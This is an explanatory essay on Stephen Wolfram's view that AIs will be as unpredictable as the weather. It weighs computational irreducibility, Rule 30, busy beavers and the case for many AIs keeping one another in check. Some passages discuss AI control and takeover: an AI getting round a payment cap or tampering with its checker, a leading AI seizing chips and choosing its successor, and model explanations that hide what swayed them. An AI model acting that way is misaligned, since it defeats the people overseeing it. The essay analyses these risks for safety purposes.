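# Stephen Wolfram's comparison of a world of many AIs to nature and the weather

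## What did Wolfram say about AIs, nature and the weather?

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist, a computer scientist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research. Since 2023 he has argued that people will come to live among artificial intelligences (AIs) much as they already live with nature. In his view, AIs will run much of the world, and nobody will be able to predict or control them fully. He thinks people will treat them roughly as they treat the weather, forecasting what they can, sometimes getting it wrong, and arranging their lives so that the surprises are bearable. He also expects many different AIs to interact in an ecosystem, with no single winner.

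Wolfram came to this view through physics and programming. He left both Eton and Oxford early, citing boredom, and had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Caltech at 20, as Katherine Mangu-Ward recounts in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, a 2024 interview for the magazine *Reason*. He later mostly left academia and built software, including the mathematics program Mathematica and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a 1,200-page book he published himself, he argued that nature runs on very simple computational rules.

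That idea shapes how he thinks about AI. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram recalls that in the early 1980s he began exploring tiny programs that do little more than apply a simple rule repeatedly. To his surprise, many of them produced great complexity. Engineers seldom see this, because they pick programs whose behaviour they can foresee. Wolfram came to think that nature produces its complexity in the same way, and he generalised this into his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. Many such systems also show what he calls computational irreducibility, meaning that nobody can find the outcome without, in effect, carrying out every step.

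Wolfram means his comparison of AIs to the weather fairly literally. Both are computations and, in his view, often irreducible. In Daniel Faggella's *Stephen Wolfram*, a podcast interview, he extends the point to geological processes and argues that nature may compute in ways as sophisticated as the human mind's.

### The statements from 2016 to 2024

Part of this view predates the comparison with the weather. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, a 2016 conversation for the website Edge, Wolfram imagined a box on a desk that thinks as well as any brain. He argued that the box would still lack goals of its own, because human goals come from the particulars of human biology, psychology and cultural history. In his view, which he has held ever since, people supply the goals and machines can take over carrying them out.

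Wolfram compared AIs to the weather in his essay of 15 March 2023, written a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In a section headed "A World Run by AIs", he expects AIs to make many decisions directly, perhaps because they are cheaper or do better in tests, or because events move too fast for people to keep up. If those AIs carry out irreducible computations, things will be "just happening" and people will not quite know why. He says people already know this situation from nature, since the weather is also a computation and science predicts only some aspects of it. He expects the same of the world's AI infrastructure, with surprises "like maybe some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". All people can really do, he says, is try to build their civilization so that such events "don't fundamentally matter" to it. He expects that there will eventually be a whole "civilization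 of AIs" running in ways people cannot readily understand, and that "like with nature, we'll coexist with it".

Wolfram doesn't hedge that last clause, but he qualifies it substantially a few paragraphs later. Humans and their ancestors have evolved together with nature for billions of years, acquiring senses and minds that pick out what is predictable in it. With AIs, he writes, people are "starting from scratch" and are likely to meet much more unpredictability than they now do in nature. Some new science may help, but he puts more weight on how people choose to set up their way of life around the AIs. He also allows that people may return to ancient ideas about fate, or come to see AIs as something like the Greek gods, who fight among themselves and sometimes affect mortals.

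Two months later, on 9 May 2023, Wolfram repeated the comparison on episode 376 of Lex Fridman's podcast. He described a trade-off in which people can either constrain an AI so tightly that they know what it will do, giving up most of what it could do, or let it run and accept the risk of something unexpected. He said people have "seen this before" in the natural world. He also talked about an "ecosystem of the AIs", but much less confidently than in the essay. There he had called such an ecosystem inevitable in the long run, while conceding that the shorter term might look different. On the podcast he qualified the idea with "maybe" and "I don't really know". The online transcript is machine-made, so the essay is safer to quote, though a summary of the episode on the site Summify also describes the ecosystem as something that "might emerge".

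Wolfram made the comparison most plainly in a talk at Northeastern University on 9 November 2023. The university's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future* (2023) reports that he imagined people protesting that they could not possibly exist in a world run by forces they do not understand. "Actually, we've been there before," he answered, since nature does plenty that people do not understand and they have found niches in which to exist. "Occasionally hurricanes happen, and with AIs it will be similar." The passage that the university printed omits his earlier mention of the ice age and his warning about starting from scratch. His remedy also differed. He said that when some crazy thing happens, people will decide that they had better build more science to understand it, whereas in the essay he had thought science the lesser part of the answer.

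In the *Reason* interview of April 2024, Wolfram discussed the idea of an AI ecosystem in other words, without comparing AIs to nature or the weather. Mangu-Ward asked whether competition among AIs might ease ethical concerns, much as a market constrains behaviour. Wolfram replied that a society of AIs is "more stable than the one AI that rules them all", and added that "at a superficial level" it prevents certain kinds of totally crazy things. In another interview, summarised by the podcast network TWiT, he again described AI civilizations alongside the human one and compared them to the natural world, which is also "off doing all kinds of complicated things".

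### What he did not say

Wolfram did not say in the *Reason* interview that AI is no existential threat, although The Decoder's news report on it, *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*, attributes that opinion to him in its headline. The rest of the headline is fair. He presented AI as the latest step in a long history of automating human work, and he doubted that it could predict the natural world the way it predicts text. When Mangu-Ward asked whether people panic too much or too little about AI, Wolfram said that it depended on which people. He talks to some who are convinced that "AIs are going to eat us all" and to others who think AIs are too stupid to do anything interesting, and he did not side with either group.

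Wolfram had taken up the question of extinction a year earlier, in a section of the 2023 essay called "So Will It End Badly?" His first response to whether AIs might wipe people out is "Well, it's perfectly possible nature could wipe us out too." He adds that, apart from accidents from space, the natural world feels close enough to some kind of equilibrium that nothing too dramatic will happen. But AIs are new, so they may be different. He sees "a certain danger" in the current tendency to centralize AI systems, because a few central systems may behave less stably than a whole ecosystem in balance. He also thinks AIs may inherit a "drive to win" from the humans they learn from, "perhaps also against us". He does not predict disaster or give probabilities, but these concerns and his example of an ice age suggest that he does not think AIs are harmless.

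In the same essay, Wolfram suggests that people could still influence AIs. He proposes an AI constitution, a set of principles that people would choose and AIs would have to follow, which has no equivalent for the weather. He hopes it might break the link between AIs and the competitive history of human evolution. He expects any such constitution to have consequences its drafters fail to foresee, including some they dislike, so he doesn't offer it as a guarantee.

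The comparison is also a rather poor fit for ChatGPT as Wolfram understood it in 2023. He tied the unpredictability, and so the AI hurricanes, to later AIs that make real use of the computation available to them. He judged that ChatGPT does almost nothing but "quite shallow" computation in practice.

### Since the debate with Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who holds that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. Afterwards a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI, gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose frontier AI research (work on the most capable systems) by May 2026. The commenter thought Wolfram was hearing some of the arguments for the first time. Near the end of the debate, Wolfram had said that he could not process much of the discussion in real time, and the commenter inferred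 that he would keep thinking about it for days and weeks.

Wolfram's later statements do not sound as if he is coming to oppose AI. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), from one of his regular question-and-answer livestreams, he called the large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "a new kind of wild animal" that turned up in 2022 and that people now have to harness. He saw little evidence that the animal was about to become much stronger or smarter. He also doubted that a moment would come when "the AI just does everything humans do", though he allowed for further sudden breakthroughs, probably including one in humanoid robots. Models have improved a great deal since he said this.

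*Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026) compares AI to a "wild horse" that needs connecting to a plow. The 2023 essay used a similar image, a donkey that has complex things going on inside it but that people use for the rather simple job of pulling a cart. Horses and hurricanes are both part of nature, but a farmer can work a horse without understanding its insides, while the most anyone can do about a hurricane is prepare for it. Wolfram now talks more about using AIs than about enduring them, at least for present-day systems.

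If anything, Wolfram now holds more firmly that AIs are hard to predict. In the same livestream he said that what goes on inside language models is irreducibly complicated, which is a different view from "quite shallow". He said nobody knows how to prove that a neural network that tells cats from dogs will never call an elephant a dog, and that the only thing to do is "just try it and see what happens".

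In another January 2026 livestream, a viewer asked about the technological singularity, the idea that progress will feed on itself until it becomes explosively fast. Wolfram said this would not happen, because irreducibility leaves an endless chain of discoveries and no master discovery that contains them all. He said of AI suddenly jumping to infinite self-improvement, "I just don't believe in that scenario." His argument rules out infinitely fast progress, but it doesn't address the more modest worry that an AI might improve itself for a while, stop far short of infinity and still end up well beyond human abilities.

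The harms he did bring up in these sessions were mostly social. In January he talked about people whose AI praises their scientific theories until they start to lose touch with reality. In *Future of Science Technology QA March 6 2026 Transcript* (2026) he said the occupations in danger include the middle range of many white-collar professions, where the work is hard but mechanical. He was not gloomy about this. He called AI "another round" of automation and said automation opens up more choices, which people then have to make.

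In *Future of Science Technology QA June 12 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram described people with "a cloud of agents" around them, AI programs that act on their behalf and may feed them all the information they get. People could then live in different realities even when they are right next to each other. This doesn't quite fit his older comparison to the weather, because neighbours share the same weather.

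The commenter's 18 months ended in May 2026, apparently without any public statement by Wolfram against frontier research. The newest essay in *Future Perspectives*, the list of his writings about the future, dates from May 2025 and is about what minds bigger than human ones might be like. The commenter had considered it four times as likely that Wolfram would make no such statement as that he would, so the outcome doesn't count against the forecast.

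Wolfram has not withdrawn the comparison. In 2026, his company's publishing arm reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* The ebook still has sections titled "A World Run by AIs" and "So Will It End Badly?"

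## Are AIs unpredictable in the way Wolfram says?

Wolfram's claim that nobody can fully predict AIs depends on computational irreducibility. His favourite example is Rule 30, a program small enough to work through by hand. It is a cellular automaton, which starts with a row of black (1) and white (0) cells and applies a fixed rule to make each new row from the last. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives the rule as Xor[p, Or[q, r]], where p, q and r are the left, centre and right of three neighbouring cells in the old row. The result is the new cell directly below q. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

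With 1 for black and 0 for white, and white cells stretching away on both sides, a single black cell grows like this:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle cell of the third row is below three black cells. Centre OR right is 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0, so the new cell is white. At the left end of the same row, the three cells above are 0, 0 and 1. Centre OR right is still 1, but 0 XOR 1 is 1, so the new cell is black.

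The leftmost cell of every later row has the same pattern of three cells above it, so it is always black. Anyone can tell, without running the program, that row one trillion begins with a black cell. Wolfram gives this as an example of a pocket of reducibility, a feature of a complicated process that people can predict by a shortcut.

Nobody has found such a shortcut for the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no visible pattern. The only known way to get its billionth cell is, in effect, to run the program that far. The order at the edges doesn't help. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page by amateur enthusiasts, explains that every diagonal parallel to the right edge eventually repeats, but that the 54th takes 4,194,304 rows to do so. The centre column moves onto a deeper diagonal with each row, and the repeats soon become too long to be useful.

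### Is Rule 30 really irreducible?

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, and Wolfram says only that he "strongly" suspects it is. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. The first billion cells don't repeat, and very nearly half of them (500,025,038) are black. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column and found no regularity.

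A yes to Wolfram's question about the nth cell would also prove less than one might expect, because the prize is only for showing that the work of computing the cell can't fall below n. Reaching that cell by running Rule 30 directly takes about n² cell updates, and Wolfram doesn't doubt that some saving is possible.

All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, although mathematicians had made some related progress. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles permanently on one colour, whatever finite pattern of black cells the program starts from. It does not rule out that the centre column ends up alternating black and white for ever. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*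 (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts by showing that a machine with finite memory that reads the row number in binary, starting from its last digit, would need at least 8,191 internal states to produce the centre column.

Mathematicians know more about a related program, Rule 110. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) describes it as Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row. There are therefore questions about its long-run behaviour that no general method can answer. But, as Wolfram points out, this result is about what some starting rows can do and doesn't show what any particular row will do. Likewise, an AI may be able to perform irreducible computations even if not everything it does is irreducible.

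### From cellular automata to AIs

Wolfram extends the argument from these programs to AIs through his Principle of Computational Equivalence. If the principle is right, people who try to predict a complicated system are no more sophisticated than it is, even with their mathematics and machines, so they can't in general work out what it will do without following it step by step. An AI that makes full use of computation will be such a system, and its surroundings may be too. To guarantee that it will "never do anything bad", someone would have to know in advance what it will do in every situation. Wolfram concludes that no set of rules can provide that guarantee. He says the only systematic way to get it is to make the AI reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

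Wolfram says much the same about people. Nobody can prove that a country's leaders won't do something crazy, and they often have. In *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, Pollack describes a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene in which Wolfram said that this limit on prediction applies even to a superintelligence. Pollack adds that the limit may matter very little in practice for how much AI disrupts human life. That seems right, since a chess program beats people without foreseeing the whole game.

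Nobody has proved the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram counts the result of an earlier prize, from 2007, as evidence for it. That result identified the simplest universal Turing machine (a Turing machine is an idealised computer). His conclusion about AIs doesn't depend on the full principle, only on some AIs being too complicated to predict with any shortcut people have.

Even then, people don't always have to wait for an event to learn how an AI would respond to it. Irreducibility means that something has to carry out the computation, but a copy of the AI can do that ahead of time. Wolfram asks how an AI would react to a "never-before-seen seismic event" and answers that people basically won't know until it happens. But testers could invent an earthquake and run the copy through it. They can't think of every earthquake, though, or of everything else that might happen.

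### What people can prove about a program

Wolfram links irreducibility to results in logic. He brings in the halting problem when he asks whether a set of principles for AIs would eventually leave them extinct or stuck in a loop, and Gödel's theorem when he asks whether such principles could settle every ethical question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. So nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever give a forbidden answer.

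These theorems are about all programs, so they don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and a few other parts work correctly.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved that most of these networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, for any combination of positions and speeds within stated ranges. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, so the method is a long way from covering a modern language model, but it did guarantee that these networks wouldn't make one particular dangerous mistake.

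People can sometimes get a guarantee without understanding the AI. Suppose a bank lets an AI propose payments and has a ten-line program block any payment above $1,000. The bank can prove the cap holds, however irreducible the AI is. But the cap won't stop the AI from making a thousand payments of $999, and the proof assumes the AI can't tamper with the program.

Wolfram allows for this when he writes that there may be "particular computationally reducible features one can be sure about". His conclusion is much stronger for a word like "bad", which covers an open-ended range of effects on the world. But part of the difficulty there comes from the lack of an exact definition rather than from irreducibility. Nobody can prove that his cat-and-dog network will never call an elephant a dog, partly because nobody has an exact definition of an elephant in terms of pixels. We would still lack that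 definition even if people could predict the network's every output.

### Predicting the broad outline

A process can also be predictable in outline even when its details are not. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, which include Rules 30 and 110. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, discarding the remaining detail. Then they looked for a new rule that would predict the symbols. The rule succeeded only if, for every possible starting row, it gave the same symbols as running the original automaton and then converting the result.

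They succeeded with 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and called a group black only if all three cells were black. A much simpler program, Rule 128, then correctly described how the large black areas shrink away.

This is good evidence that an irreducible system need not be unpredictable at every scale, but it doesn't show that the predictable part will be interesting. Rule 110 was the only program in the family that Israeli and Goldenfeld could call irreducible based on a proof, and the predictable version they found is trivial. It tracks one pattern of five cells that Rule 110 never produces, so nothing is left to track after the first step. Rule 30 was among the 16 programs they failed to simplify, and they didn't know whether this was because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason.

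Physics relies on the same kind of blurring. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can predict the path of any one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature of the office is easy to predict.

AIs have features like this too. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had used much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast GPT-4's final average error in predicting text. Nobody can use such an average to tell whether the model will deceive a particular user on a particular day. A predictable average helps most when no single event matters very much, but people's worries about AIs often concern single events.

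### Why the weather is hard to forecast

The weather is a somewhat awkward example of irreducibility because forecasts fail mainly from sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that small differences at the start grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in 1961 when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. This sensitivity is the central feature of what is now called chaos. No one can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts slightly wrong and gets worse.

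A process can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. People often treat chaos and irreducibility as the same thing, as Pollack does in listing the weather among systems that have no shortcut. One chaotic process with a shortcut starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops anything before the decimal point, and repeats. It is chaotic because an error in the starting number doubles each round, so after 20 rounds the error is about a million times larger. Yet we can jump straight to round n by multiplying the starting number by 2ⁿ and dropping the whole part once. Rule 30 is also chaotic, since the effects of changing one cell spread through the pattern, but that isn't why its centre column is hard to predict. The starting row is known exactly, with one black cell, and still no one has found a way to jump ahead.

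Forecasters take a shortcut by leaving out nearly all the detail, which lets them compute the coming week's weather far faster than the atmosphere produces it. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was then as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

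AI models have since provided faster shortcuts for predicting the weather. Remi Lam and colleagues reported in 2023 that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather, could make a ten-day forecast in less than a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024, its successor GenCast, which gives a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead, beat the leading conventional system of that kind on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both conventional systems, put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025.

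Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast the weather, even with better shortcuts. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making the initial measurements ten times more accurate would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by at most about five days.

AIs are like Rule 30 in that measurement error isn't the obstacle to predicting them, because a developer has an exact copy of the model and can know exactly what went into it. They are like the weather in that, once a model is at work, its input comes from users and websites that nobody can foresee, and a small change in wording may change what it does. Testers have a great advantage over meteorologists because they can return an AI to the same state and run it again a thousand times. But they are at a disadvantage in that companies replace their AI models every few months, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

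### Do present-day AIs compute irreducibly?

Wolfram says that a neural network on its own is not unpredictable in this way. In most such networks, he writes, data "ripples once through the system" from input to output. A single pass has only as many successive steps as the network has layers, while a Turing machine can process its data repeatedly, for as many steps as the computation requires. Wolfram therefore calls the network's computation "shallow" and says that it can't show irreducibility.

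The output is still hard to guess, because a language model has too many connections for anyone to follow a pass by eye and more possible inputs than anyone could test. But these obstacles differ from irreducibility, and better science might reduce them. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) says people "don't yet scientifically understand" how language models represent ideas, and the "yet" allows for progress that irreducibility would rule out.

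The 2023 essay also mentions a way for ChatGPT to do more computation than a single pass allows. ChatGPT writes one piece of a word at a time and takes all the text so far as input for the next. Wolfram suspected that this loop could in principle carry out any computation if the model used very long text as its working memory, but he thought it hardly did so in practice.

Models now use that loop much more. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, may write thousands of words of working before they answer, and each word feeds into the next. Agents also work for hours, keep notes, and write and run programs. If an agent runs Rule 30 and acts on the billionth cell of the centre column, there is no known shortcut for predicting what it will do. So Wolfram's argument applies better to the AIs of 2026 than to the ChatGPT he was writing about.

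It still doesn't follow that the conduct people care about is irreducible. An agent that books a flight may take thousands of steps and very predictably end up with a ticket. People can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, though they can't rely on it completely. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint, such as the right answer always being option A in the examples, could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation.

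### Checking a proof and trusting an agent

People can sometimes verify a result they could not have foreseen. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand such a result, but people can know that it is correct without understanding it.

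The check works because a proof is finished and the statement it proves is exact. People still have to make sure that the statement is the right one, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier batch of AI proofs in Lean. But what an agent will do next month hasn't happened yet, and no one has an exact statement of "does nothing bad" to check it against. A correct proof from an AI also doesn't show how the same AI would behave with access to a bank account.

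Developers can still use part of the method. They can have an agent submit its work for checking before anyone uses it, as long as they can say precisely what correct work is. They can do this for a sorting program or a chip design with an exact specification, but not for advice to a government.

### A natural science of AIs

Wolfram answers the charge that he makes AIs sound hopelessly mysterious by arguing that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which people can keep finding forever. In *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, an interview with Walker, he describes these pockets as places where people can "jump ahead" and so arrive at an invention or a new scientific law. Finding these pockets in AIs would take a new natural science that studies AIs from the outside, much as people study nature.

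In the 2023 essay, Wolfram expects people working on this science to find overall laws of AI behaviour, much as physicists measure a few combined quantities in a gas instead of following every molecule. He thinks these laws might look like the laws of physics or be closer to psychology.

Researchers have also begun to look inside AI models. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge and even claimed to be it. Although the model is a very complicated system, changing this one part of it had a fairly predictable effect.

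But even an endless supply of pockets of reducibility may not include a useful one. The left edge of Rule 30 is completely predictable, but it gives no information about the centre column. Wolfram raises this doubt himself when he imagines a future science of disembodied minds. He asks whether its predictable features would be interesting to people now, and answers, "Maybe some of them will be." For AIs, the most important question is whether they will do serious harm, and we can't tell from irreducibility alone whether that is predictable.

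Unlike meteorologists, AI developers build the thing they are trying to predict. They can limit what an AI has access to, or choose a design that is easier to analyse, so that the behaviour they most need to predict becomes predictable. Wolfram is right that this reduces what the AI can do, but people might well accept that for a system that runs a power station.

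## Would many AIs keep any one of them from dominating?

An unpredictable AI is less dangerous if other AIs can hold it in check. Wolfram thinks that in the long run they will, because no AI can stay ahead of all the rest. In the 2023 essay, he considers whether AIs might improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates. He argues that computational irreducibility rules this out, since it implies that no system can be best at everything. For any achievement someone specifies, he writes, some possible program exceeds it. He concludes that there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs "with no single winner".

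His example is how long a Turing machine can run before it halts. Whatever limit someone sets, some machine runs past it and then halts. But a machine can do this just by being bigger, without any intelligence. To exceed a limit of a million steps, we can build a machine with a million and one internal states that goes through each of them once and then stops.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Wolfram credits the general result to metabiology, a field that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin founded to study evolution as a process that acts on software. In the basic model, which Chaitin describes in *Proving Darwin* (2012), an organism is a program that calculates one whole number and stops. A bigger number means a fitter organism. A mutation is another program, picked at random, that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. The new organism replaces the old one if its number is bigger.

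Chaitin chose this contest because it has no end. A program that multiplies beats one that adds, a program that takes powers beats both, and there is always a faster-growing method to find. Chaitin proved that fitness in the model rises without limit. Evolution needs roughly between N² and N³ mutations to reach the largest number that any program of N bits can produce, while trying programs blindly takes about 2ᴺ attempts.

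But Chaitin's model has only one organism at a time, which lasts until a fitter one replaces it, so it doesn't produce an ecosystem. If AIs developed like that, people would live under one dominant AI after another. Chaitin also has to assume an "oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether a mutated program will ever stop, because no real computer can do this for every program.

### A champion at every size

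The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how much Wolfram's example depends on size. They concern Turing machines that work on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step the machine reads one cell. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The busy beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when started on a tape of all zeros.

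This machine is a champion among those with two states:

| State | If the cell is 0 | If the cell is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | keep 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | keep 1, move right, halt |

Starting in state A, it halts after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape. No two-state machine that halts runs longer. The longest run is 21 steps with three states, 107 with four, and 47,176,870 with five.

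Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989, but for decades nobody knew whether another machine could beat it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved that none can in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a computer checked the proof. The six-state champion is still unknown. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* counts 608 machines whose behaviour was undecided on 30 October 2026, with equivalent machines counted as one.

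There is still a longest run at six states, even if no one ever finds it, because there are only finitely many six-state machines. The same is true at every fixed size. Wolfram's argument needs unlimited size, but real AIs run on a limited number of chips. One of the AIs that exist at any given time could be the best at everything that matters in a contest between them.

Wolfram could make a better case from the limits on what AIs can prove. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state Turing machine that halts only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict one another. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove the value of the busy beaver number for 748 states. An AI that reasoned only from these axioms would therefore have a permanent gap in its mathematics, which an AI with stronger axioms might fill. In this sense, no fixed reasoner is best at everything, but an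 AI with such a gap could still have the abilities it needs to take control of a bank.

### Dominating without being best at everything

Humans look like a counterexample, since they seem to be the top intelligence on Earth. Wolfram could reply that they aren't, because his Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that the weather computes as powerfully as a brain.

That answer doesn't rule out domination. The weather's computing power gives it no control over what people do with the land, and people dominate other large animals without being best at everything. Dogs have a better sense of smell and cheetahs run faster, but the survival of both depends largely on human decisions. Likewise, an AI could dominate others by being ahead in a few things, such as money, computing power, persuasion and hacking.

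An AI with an early lead might also keep its rivals from running. The program that would beat it exists among all possible programs, but someone still has to find that program and run it on chips. If the leading AI controls the chips, this may never happen. If the leading AI finds the better program itself, it may make that program its own successor.

Irreducibility limits the leading AI too, since it can't foresee everything its rivals will do. This is a good reason to doubt that any AI could dominate completely and forever. But we can't infer from it how long an AI could dominate, and even a few centuries of domination would be a serious problem for the people living through it.

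### Before there is a balance

Wolfram concedes that the ecosystem may arrive only in the long run, and until then he worries about centralised AI and an inherited "drive to win". He doesn't expect the centralisation to last, because he attributes it to current technological and commercial forces, not to anything intrinsic to AI. He suggests that every person or organisation might eventually have an AI with its own principles.

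AI is still fairly centralised in late 2026. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, although Chinese companies publish models that are not far behind and that anyone with enough hardware can run. The number of agents at work can make the field look more varied than it is. Puri (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later. All of those agents worked for one company on one task, so they were not separate powers that could check one another.

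Wolfram proposes his AI constitution for this interval. He would like people to write most of it in a precise computational language, and suggests his company's Wolfram Language. Some of the constitution's terms would remain fuzzy, and neural networks would have to fill them in from examples. Different groups could adopt different constitutions, as countries have different laws, but they would need a way to settle matters that affect everyone. He also imagines programs automatically carrying out a huge network of contracts on top of these constitutions, "essentially to 'run the world'".

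Wolfram expects the constitution to have unforeseen consequences that would be hard to correct. Legislators and judges patch human law when surprises come up, but AIs that run the world by themselves and treat the constitution much like a set of axioms would have no way to recognise a bad result as a bug. People couldn't write enough patches beforehand either, because new situations will always come up that a finite set of axioms doesn't cover. Wolfram also considers a constitution that evolves by itself, but objects that nobody could predict whether it would evolve in the right direction.

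Much of this difficulty arises because he assumes that people switch the system on and then leave it alone. They could instead keep the right to amend the constitution, as countries do. Since at least 2023, Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a constitution written in ordinary English, and it published a new version in January 2026. Irreducibility means that such revisions will never be finished, but it doesn't prevent them from working. They depend on people noticing a problem while they can still correct it, and on the AIs' owners wanting to correct it. A constitution also doesn't constrain an AI whose developer never adopted it.

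### The case for diversity

Some researchers have turned an argument much like Wolfram's into a safety proposal. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AIs, because their behaviour is undecidable and irreducible. They therefore recommend having many AIs with different, partly overlapping goals, so that if one becomes harmful, those closest to human interests could work together against it.

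The 2025 preprint of the study, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, also argues that if the agents are independent, the chance that all of them are harmful at the same time falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, if each of five independent AIs has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

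If each of five AIs independently has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and it rises with every AI we add. Diversity protects people only if the remaining AIs can and will stop the harmful one. The risks may also not be independent, because AIs learn from much the same text and often from one another's output. If there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes all of them harmful, the chance that all five become harmful is at least 1%, and adding a thousand more AIs with the same flaw doesn't reduce it.

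To test their idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten debates on ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, in two settings. In one, a human expert tried to provoke a group of mostly commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue subversive positions against other open models. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

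The commercial models seldom shifted and kept to a few groups of similar ideas, while the open models shifted often and produced more than 12 groups. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents this as a trade-off, because the commercial models are hard to push into harmful positions but also harder to correct once they go wrong.

The experiment is weak evidence that diversity makes people safer. It measured what models said in debates, and no model had any power that the others needed to check. Its measure of opinion shifts was also loose, since 60% of it came from changes in a comment's emotional tone and complexity and only 40% from its meaning. The subversive agents were the ones that swayed the open models. The researchers count this openness to influence as resilience, but it would equally help someone spread a harmful idea.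 They conclude that the main risk from AI is misuse by people, which makes easily swayed models a doubtful safeguard.

### When many agents interact

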